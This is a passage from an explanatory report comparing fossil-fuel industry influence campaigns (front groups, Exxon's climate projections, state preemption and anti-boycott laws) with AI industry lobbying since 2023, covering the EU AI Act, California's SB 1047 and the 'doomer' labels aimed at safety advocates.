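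Market research shaped how the Information Council for the Environment presented itself to the public. People in the survey trusted technical experts most and industry spokespeople less, and they took a group with the council's name for a technical source. The advertisements ran in Fargo, Flagstaff and Bowling Green, according to Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Climate Denial Ad Campaign*. In one, the council asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer. In notes filed with the council's papers, Minnesota's state climatologist reported that 1990 had been the city's fourth-warmest year.

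The council fits the definition of a front group fairly well. Utilities paid for it, and their trade association assured a member company in Arizona that it could distance itself from the advertisements. But the disguise was thin, because the council's letterhead named its officers' employers. People who wrote in for information could see who ran it, though someone who only heard the radio advertisement probably could not.

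In April 1998, after the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, an informal group of industry representatives and free-market think tanks met at the American Petroleum Institute (API) to plan a larger effort. Joe Walker, who did public relations for the API, wrote in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998) that the treaty's opponents had fought it on economic grounds and left the science unchallenged, and that arguing from cost alone made the United States look selfish. In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58 percent became more likely to oppose the treaty when told that some scientists doubted the evidence for long-term, human-caused change. Among the conditions Walker listed under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When" was that the public and the media recognize uncertainties in climate science.

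The method resembled the cigarette companies' in 1954. The group would recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, brief science writers across the country and supply teaching materials to schools. It would also found a nonprofit Global Climate Science Data Center, which Walker called "a sound scientific alternative to the IPCC", with $5 million over at least two years. Staff on loan from companies and trade associations would run the center at first. Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company had representatives in the group.

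Phil Clapp, an environmental campaigner, gave the plan to The New York Times. Its story, reprinted in the Congressional Record as *Industrial Group Plans to Battle Climate Treaty* (1998), quoted Walker as calling the plan "very, very tentative" and saying that nobody had yet asked executives to pay for it. The Global Climate Coalition defended the plan as a chance for the public to hear from more experts, and accused activists of trying to block open discussion. In the House the next day, Representative George Miller compared the plan to the tobacco companies' campaign against the evidence on cancer.

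Clapp expected the exposure to ruin fundraising for the plan, so it is better evidence of what industry representatives wanted than of what they did. The coalition was also short of money. According to Brulle, it showed no sign of running a significant publicity campaign in 1998 because most member companies thought the Senate would block Kyoto anyway.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Casting doubt on the science was deceptive only if the companies had reason to know better. Exxon offers the best test because it ran a well-documented climate research program. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside researchers, and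 took the other four from published work.

The study compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its publication to 2019 or to the projection's last year, if that came sooner. One measure was simply warming per decade. But a sound model will predict too much warming if its users assume too much carbon dioxide, so a second measure corrected for this. It used radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences:

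implied climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square meter, so the result is the warming that a doubling would cause. Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming per decade, and 12 passed on the corrected measure. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of a single forecast. When the study counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade and 9 of 12 on the corrected measure. The published range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these different ways of counting.

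A projection with wide error bars can easily pass such a test, so the study also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72 percent on warming per decade and 75 percent on the corrected measure, while 18 academic and government projections averaged 69 percent on both. The earliest projection, from 1977, scored poorly because it predicted too much warming.

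The company's leaders described such models very differently in public. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo had set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

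ExxonMobil rejected the study's conclusions. In *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023) quote company spokesman Todd Spitler as saying that those who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". Spitler said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. Scientific American reported that he also pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications that the company had made available to the public.

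Exxon's scientists published many of their results in journals, which is a good answer to the charge of secrecy. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, had held back much of its data. But Exxon's record of publishing doesn't explain why two chief executives dismissed models that agreed with the company's own. The scientists' projections had an average uncertainty of about 21 percent either way, small enough to rule out the possibility that people were not warming the planet.

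Supran and Oreskes, two of the study's three authors, have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment. Readers may reasonably discount their view of the company's motives, but other researchers can check the scores. Most of the predicted warming had not yet happened in 1985, so a score calculated in 2023 can't establish how confident an executive should have been then. By 2013, executives could no longer use that as an excuse for doubting the predictions.

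### A product that states depend on

The industry kept lobbying against federal limits, notably the Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Its newer tactics, however, depended on state legislatures. There, a warning about shortages or higher bills carries more weight from an oil company than a similar warning from a cigarette company, because people can stop smoking without disrupting the economy but need fuel for transport, heat and power until something else can replace it.

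Some states also rely on the industry to pay for public services. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, a review of research, reports that states that come to depend on fossil fuel companies for jobs and taxes tend to make concessions to them. Wyoming, North Dakota, West Virginia and Louisiana are among the most dependent and have some of the weakest environmental policies. Legislators in these states have reasons to protect the industry even if it never donates to them. The tobacco industry had comparable allies only in the states that grew tobacco.

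### Pipeline protests and heavier penalties

In 2016 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and thousands of supporters camped near the route of the Dakota Access oil pipeline in North Dakota, which they said threatened the tribe's water and sacred sites. In May 2017 Oklahoma enacted House Bill 1123, which covered pipelines, refineries and other "critical infrastructure". The law made it a felony to trespass with intent to damage a site or impede its operations, punishable by a fine of at least $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Damaging a site could bring up to ten years in prison. An organization that conspired with an offender faced ten times the fine.

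The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, soon adopted a version of the Oklahoma law. In 1998, Walker had named the council as a group that could distribute the API plan's money. A trade association of oil refiners lobbied for similar bills, and more than a dozen other states passed them.

Supporters defended the laws on grounds of safety and energy security. They could point to October 2016, when climate activists closed valves on five pipelines carrying Canadian oil into the United States, which the operators considered dangerous. But trespass and sabotage were already crimes. The new laws mainly increased the penalties for civil disobedience and, through the rule on organizations, gave groups a reason to avoid protests they could not fully control.

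### City gas bans and state preemption

States used preemption laws, which tobacco companies had sought against local smoking bans, to block local bans on gas for stoves and furnaces in new buildings. Berkeley adopted the country's first ban on gas connections in new buildings in July 2019, and Arizona passed the first state law against such bans seven months later. Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee followed in 2020, according to *Gas Interests Threaten Local Authority*, by the environmental group NRDC. Twenty-three states had such laws by May 2023, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New York to Ban Fossil Fuels in New Buildings* (2023), and 27 had them by August 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Gas Bans Impact Housing Affordability as Electric Rates Soar* (2025).

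Tobacco preemption took more than a decade to spread as far. Supporters of these "energy choice" laws also did not need to offer a weak statewide restriction in exchange, as supporters of the tobacco bills usually had. They asked legislators only to protect access to a fuel that many voters already used.

S&P Global (2024) reported that gas utilities and home builders were among the main advocates of state laws blocking local gas bans. The academic study *The natural gas industry, the Republican Party, and state preemption* found that industry groups claimed influence over key bills. But lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their influence. The study also found that the states that passed these laws were more Republican and more conservative than the rest, so some might have acted without being asked. The laws covered 47 percent of the US population, but similar bills often stalled in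 politically divided states, so the number of states with such laws probably overstates how many local bans they prevented.

The industry argued that households should choose their own fuel, and that bans would raise utility bills and eliminate jobs. Home builders had their own reasons to agree, since bans would force them to change how they built. The evidence on bills is weaker than the industry's claim. The home builders' own article attributes rising electricity prices first to AI data centers and the wider shift to electricity, and adds only that gas bans "might be" another cause. But the argument for choice won votes as well as lobbying battles. In November 2024, voters in Washington state approved a measure against gas bans, and voters in Berkeley itself rejected a tax on natural gas, according to E&E News' *Gas bans gain steam despite industry wins*.

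Opponents also argued that federal law already preempted the bans. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Gas Appliances, Energy Policy, and Federalism* (2026) traces the litigation. The California Restaurant Association sued Berkeley, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a national law on appliance efficiency barred the city's ordinance. Berkeley repealed it the next year. In January 2026 the Justice Department sued two other California cities, which then amended or withdrew their bans. Five months later the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, interpreted the same law the opposite way and upheld restrictions in New York, so the question remains open in much of the country.

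### Divestment and anti-boycott laws

Divestment campaigns, which began on American campuses in the early 2010s, asked universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The sales did little direct financial harm because other investors bought the shares, but the campaigns helped stigmatize the companies. By 2020 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had announced that its actively managed funds would drop companies that earned much of their revenue from coal. Several large banks had also stopped financing new oil drilling in the Arctic, so disapproval could now affect a company's borrowing costs.

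Texas responded in June 2021 with Senate Bill 13, which adapted a 2017 state law against boycotts of Israel. It directed the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, to list financial companies that boycotted energy companies. Boycotting included refusing to deal with a company because it produced or sold fossil fuels, but not criticizing the industry or refusing to deal for an "ordinary business purpose." State pension and school funds had to warn each listed firm in which they held shares, and sell those shares if the firm did not stop the boycott within 90 days. Before signing a public contract worth $100,000 or more, a company with at least ten full-time employees had to certify in writing that it did not boycott energy companies.

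The law was part of a wider campaign against ESG investing, the practice of weighing environmental, social and governance factors when choosing investments. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank with donors in the oil and gas industry, promoted it. West Virginia, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed similar laws in 2022.

Supporters argued that an asset manager who pursued climate goals with a retired teacher's savings was breaching fiduciary duty, the obligation to manage other people's money solely in their interest. They also cited energy security, because a few large lenders acting together could deprive a lawful industry of capital without any legislature voting for it. That concern is reasonable in a state whose school fund earns money from oil and gas.

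The argument from fiduciary duty also counts against the law, because the law told pension funds to sell investments for reasons other than their return. The legislature anticipated this and exempted funds from any requirement that conflicted with their fiduciary duty. The law's definition of a boycott is harder to defend. It excludes banks that avoid coal for an ordinary business purpose, such as expecting coal to lose money, but covers those that avoid it on principle, and Texas officials cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

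The comptroller's first list, in August 2022, named BlackRock and nine European financial firms. BlackRock objected that it had invested more than $100 billion of its clients' money in Texas energy companies. In June 2025, after BlackRock had left two international investor alliances on climate, the comptroller took it off the list.

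## AI lobbying since 2023: its growth, aims and first results

Fossil fuel companies organized within a year of global warming becoming a public issue, and lobbying on AI grew just as quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported that the number of organizations lobbying the US government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 460 organizations in 2023 (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*) and 648 companies in 2024 (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025).

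### Organizations, lobbyists and spending by year

Public Citizen, a consumer group, uses a wider definition. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched federal disclosure reports for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles and found 3,570 lobbyists working on these subjects in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Lobbying in general grew much more slowly, with spending on all subjects rising by about a quarter over the same three years, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*.

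Company totals come from the quarterly reports that federal law requires. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) covers the full year. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covers the start of 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) covers the second quarter of that year. The earliest figures are the least certain. PowerMap (2026) gives OpenAI's 2023 spending as $260,000, while PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times figure of $380,000. PowerMap also lists Meta's 2025 total under 2024, so the table uses OpenSecrets' figure for 2024.

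| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | 158 | 451 to 460 | 648 | – | – |
| Organizations lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles (Public Citizen) | just over 300 | – | – | more than 1,000 | – |
| Lobbyists on those three subjects (Public Citizen) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 | – |
| OpenAI | – | $0.26m to $0.38m | $1.8m | $3.0m | $2.2m to June |
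| Anthropic | – | $0.3m | $0.7m | $2.3m to September | $3.6m to June |
| Nvidia | – | – | $0.6m | $4.9m | $2.6m to June |
| Meta | – | $19.2m | $24.4m | $26.3m | $19.0m to September |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | – | $1.4m to June | – |

A dash means that none of these compilers gives a comparable figure.

Lobbying spending grew fastest at the two specialist AI developers, from a very low base. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, increased its spending more than sevenfold in 2025 and then cut it. Meta spends far more. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), up slightly from $5.8 million a year earlier.

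Sources disagree about how much the other companies spent on lobbying in the third quarter, though both published totals show a record. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' totals in The Next Web's report add up to only $4.4 million. The Albanian news site 24 Orë also gave a lower third-quarter total, nearly $6 million, in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026). Double counting may explain the gap, because a company's own total should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, as LegiList points out, and adding the firms' reported fees counts that money twice.

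### What the filings leave out

Organizations that lobby the federal government report their total lobbying spending each quarter and list the subjects they lobbied on, but they do not have to divide the total among those subjects. Meta's $26.3 million for 2025 therefore covers all its federal lobbying, not just AI. The largest technology companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz's reports cover cryptocurrency as well as AI. Even OpenAI lobbied on copyright, and its nonprofit parent separately reported another $150,000 in mid-2025.

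Counting lobbyists by keyword has a similar problem. Public Citizen's count included 28 lobbyists for the American Hospital Association, although AI may have been a small part of their work. Companies outside software and services accounted for most of the corporate lobbying that Tanglis and O'Grady found. The search also misses some relevant work, since a company that writes "energy infrastructure" on its form may be lobbying about data centers.

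Federal lobbying reports omit much political activity. Companies do not have to report grants to researchers or advertisements meant to improve their image. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying generally do not have to register. Lobbying of state governments appears only in state records, so the federal totals exclude lobbying over California's main AI safety bill. They also exclude election spending, which is much larger. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups for that year's midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

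The filings don't show which side an organization took, either. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects. It has publicly supported tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Nvidia has opposed, yet any total for "AI lobbying" includes both companies' spending. POGO reports that companies' positions vary and that some favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

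### How the sums compare with tobacco, climate and revenue

By OpenSecrets' count, tobacco companies spent roughly $70 million on federal lobbying in 1998, the year of the McCain bill. That is around $140 million in today's prices. No group of AI companies comes close to that on AI alone. Eleven of the largest technology, social media and AI companies, together with their main trade associations, spent $41.8 million on all subjects in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026). At that rate they would spend about $84 million a year, only part of it on AI. The tobacco companies also faced a more immediate threat, because Congress came closer to passing the McCain bill than it has to restricting frontier AI.

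Climate is a better match, because many industries lobbied on it and had different aims. Brulle (2018), in *The Climate Lobby*, used disclosure reports to estimate that organizations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016. This was about $120 million a year, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, or 4.6 percent of the $2.8 billion in fees they reported. The figures are only roughly comparable, because Bloomberg Government counts only outside firms while Brulle also counts companies' own staff, but AI now seems to make up about as large a share of federal lobbying as climate did from 2000 to 2016.

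The imbalance between the sides may be smaller in AI than in fossil fuels. Brulle found that fossil fuel companies, utilities and transportation companies together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. In AI, business clients hired 82 percent of lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's 2025 data, or between four and five for each one hired by other clients. But those other clients include universities and unions with their own concerns, so safety advocates account for only part of the remaining 18 percent.

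Fast growth in lobbying can also reflect fast growth in the company. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. Its lobbying as a share of revenue was therefore:

2024: $1.76 million ÷ $3.7 billion = 0.048 percent

2025: $2.99 million ÷ $13 billion = 0.023 percent

OpenAI's lobbying budget grew by 70 percent while lobbying's share of its revenue fell by half, so the growth is weak evidence that the company had become more determined to influence the government. In 2025 it spent about $230 on federal lobbying for every million dollars of revenue. If a serious threat appeared, it could spend ten times as much with little effect on its finances.

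### Public requests for regulation in 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. Independent experts would check compliance. Cigarette companies did not ask for regulation at the equivalent stage.

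Henshall found that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but pressed for lighter or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. The best-documented case comes from Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was "not a high-risk system" in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI wanted to keep general-purpose models out of the category with the law's strictest duties.

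These positions do not strictly contradict each other. Altman's proposed license was for models above some level of capability, and GPT-3 might well have fallen below it. A company can also support a rule in principle and think a particular draft is bad. But OpenAI's requests in Europe are better evidence of its preferences, because the European draft was about to become law, while the Senate proposal was a sketch that committed the company to nothing.

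### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI by how it is used. The proposal set strict duties for AI in listed high-risk settings, such as hiring and credit scoring, and did not mention general-purpose models. Legislators then had to decide who should be responsible when a small company builds a hiring tool on a large company's model.

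Supporters of regulating the models themselves argued that only the developer can test a model thoroughly or fix it, and that one flaw could spread to thousands of products. Opponents replied that nobody can judge a model's risk without knowing its use. They also feared that strict requirements would hurt European start-ups more than American companies with large legal departments.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but might leave Europe if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In June the European Parliament voted to place duties on all developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt. Over 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter warning that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness.

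The most effective opposition came late, from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral AI, a promising French developer, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against rules for the models. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, had been France's digital minister.

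American companies also had plenty of access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Google, Apple and Amazon each meet EU officials more often than any European company does, though this covers policy in general, not just AI. On general-purpose models, two small European companies may have had more influence than the large American ones, because their governments saw them as national assets. Oil and gas companies had similar support from states that depended on them for jobs and taxes.

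The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data, and most must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

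The three governments therefore failed to replace law with voluntary codes. The industry still benefited, because the final text reserved the heaviest duties for the largest models and let developers use a code of practice as one way to show compliance. But narrowing the duties also answered a reasonable objection about start-ups, so legislators might have done it without any lobbying. This makes the Act better evidence of the limits of lobbying than of its effects.

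### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California came closer than any other American state to a binding law on catastrophic risk from AI, but the opponents won. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

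Wiener argued that the bill mostly required the largest developers to run safety tests they had already promised to run. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company it would have covered. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Their most substantial argument was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers or foresee every change a stranger might make, so liability for later harm could discourage companies from releasing such models. Many academics shared this worry. Critics also said that computing power was a crude measure of danger and that the feared harms were speculative. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that rules on such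 risks should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision of the bill in its letter.

Anthropic instead offered in July to support the bill if legislators amended it, objecting mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August legislators removed a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements. They also sharply limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model caused harm, and changed the developers' duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

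This is the clearest effect of AI lobbying in either case, because the company published its requests and Wiener acknowledged adopting several of them. It is less clear whether the amendments weakened the bill or repaired it. The change from "reasonable assurance" to a duty of reasonable care can be defended because courts know the second standard, and nobody knew exactly what the first would require. Waiting for harm before imposing penalties is harder to defend, because the bill was about catastrophes.

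Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Most of the companies had complained that the bill did too much, so his concern about small models differed from theirs.

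Other evidence suggests that their case still mattered. Earlier that month Newsom had said, as opponents did, that the bill could have a chilling effect on open-source AI. His veto message noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from the state had also opposed the bill, which made a veto politically easier for a Democratic governor. Concern for the state's economy could also have led a governor to the same decision without any lobbying. Newsom also commissioned the expert report on frontier AI that later drew lessons from tobacco, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law by Wiener that relied mainly on transparency.

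### What experts saw as the main channels of influence

Direct lobbying is only one way to influence a law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation in the United States. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that give some goals too much weight over others.

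| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status: policymakers' respect for prominent people in the industry | 7 |
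| Media capture | 7 |

Of the channels the experts described, only advocacy would regularly appear in lobbying reports. If the experts are right, spending totals miss the most important channel, agenda-setting, and several others. But 17 interviews can establish only what informed people believed early in the debate. The experts were not a random sample, and the interviews did not measure how often companies succeed in setting the agenda.

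*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments that companies, universities and others had sent to US agencies on 40 possible rules or requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited considerably more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Private meetings may be different, but outsiders cannot check how much evidence lobbyists cite in them. Organizations lobbying on AI sent more than 1,100 lobbyists to the White House in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024).

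### Estimating what lobbying changed

Congress has done little to regulate AI since 2023. In 2024 lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's campaign had succeeded, pointing to the lack of movement on bills to regulate AI. Tanglis and O'Grady go further, saying that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their count of lobbyists can't show this, because lobbying usually increases when legislators take an interest in a subject, and Congress fails to pass most bills whether or not anyone lobbies against them. By October 2026 members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to POGO. Showing that lobbyists blocked a bill would require an estimate of its chances without them.

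In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) attempted this for the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. They used prices from a prediction market, where people had bet on whether the United States would adopt such a system, as daily estimates of the probability. They then looked at how each company's share price moved when that probability changed. If a company's shares fell as the bill became more likely, investors expected it to lose from the bill, and the size of the fall indicated how much.

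Finally, Meng and Rode combined these expected gains and losses with the companies' lobbying spending in a mathematical model of a contest between the two sides. The model let them estimate how effective each side's spending was and what would have happened if nobody had lobbied. They concluded that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Multiplied by the climate damage that the bill would have prevented, the lower chance had an expected cost of $60 billion:

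0.13 × about $460 billion = $60 billion

The method assumes that bettors judged the bill's chances fairly well, that investors understood how it would affect each company, and that companies set their lobbying budgets sensibly in light of those stakes. It also treats reported lobbying as the means of influence, so it could credit lobbying with the effects of campaign donations or advertising. The $60 billion depends on a disputed estimate of the damage from each ton of carbon dioxide. The 13 points are more informative than the dollar figure, and they suggest that even a very large campaign changed the odds but did not decide the outcome on its own.

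No comparable estimate exists for SB 1047 or the AI Act, and the method would have been hard to apply to either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had no publicly traded shares at the time, so researchers could not use share prices to estimate how much investors expected each company to lose. Meta and Google did have traded shares, but a single state's AI bill probably affected too little of their business to move the price noticeably. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be easier to study. The Next Web's report on the second quarter of 2026 described them as seeking influence ahead of their stock-market debuts, after which researchers could compare each company's share price with the changing odds of a bill.

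## "Doomer" and "cult": labels for AI safety advocates since 2023

While companies lobbied over bills such as SB 1047, some investors, executives and officials attacked the bills' supporters. Their usual word is "doomer", an older term for someone who expects society to collapse. In AI, it means someone who thinks advanced systems may well kill or overpower humanity. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", means someone who wants to slow AI development. Safety researchers supplied part of this vocabulary, since many call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)".

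Many of the attacks also name effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to decide how their time and money can do the most good. Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the movement grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention. Some members, called longtermists, came to treat protecting future generations from catastrophes, including those AI might cause, as a top priority. The movement's reputation suffered when its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud.

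### Who used the labels, and where

| Date | Speaker | Setting | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, investor | Essay | "They are paid to be doomers" |
| November 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser and venture capitalist | Comments on public distrust of AI | "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
| January 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Podcast | "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" |
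| April 2026 | Sriram Krishnan, White House AI adviser and investor | Post on X after an attack on Sam Altman's home | "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite" |
| April 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI executive | Newspaper interview, on "the doomers" | "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" |
| April 2026 | Fortune, a business magazine | Headline about the suspect | "a 20-year-old AI doomer" |
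| September 2026 | US Defense Department | Post on X | "Americanism, not effective altruism" |
| September 2026 | President Donald Trump | Conversation with Huang, on fears of an AI takeover | "The whole thing is a hoax" |

Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made most of the later accusations in one essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He sorted supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from rules that keep out competitors. The names come from Prohibition, which both devout reformers and illegal liquor sellers had reason to support. He counted professional AI safety experts among the Bootleggers and likened the believers to California's cults, a few of which had ended in violence. But he also accepted that questioning people's motives was not enough, and went on to dispute their arguments.

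That October, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) called deaths that faster AI development could have prevented "a form of murder". It described its enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people. Its list of those ideas, reproduced by 404 Media, included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the list spoiled an otherwise powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than the innovation itself.

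Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, initially used milder language. In its August 2025 launch statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), it opposed both policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States and "those who support that agenda". By April 2026, super PACs tied to Meta, OpenAI and technology investors were calling safety advocates "doomers" who impeded American progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

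Huang objected mostly to the consequences of the pessimism, which Gizmodo quoted him as calling "extremely hurtful". Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reports his reasoning that constant talk of the end of the world scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

People without a known stake in the industry use such labels too. The Fortune headline in the table ran above a news report, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Wright (2026) mostly blamed Silicon Valley and compared a podcast that Sacks co-hosts to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, but also called the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky "Doomer-in-chief". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) recounts how two critics of the industry, the philosopher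 Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 for a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru wanted to discredit the people building AI as well as those warning about it.

### Blame after the attack on Sam Altman's home

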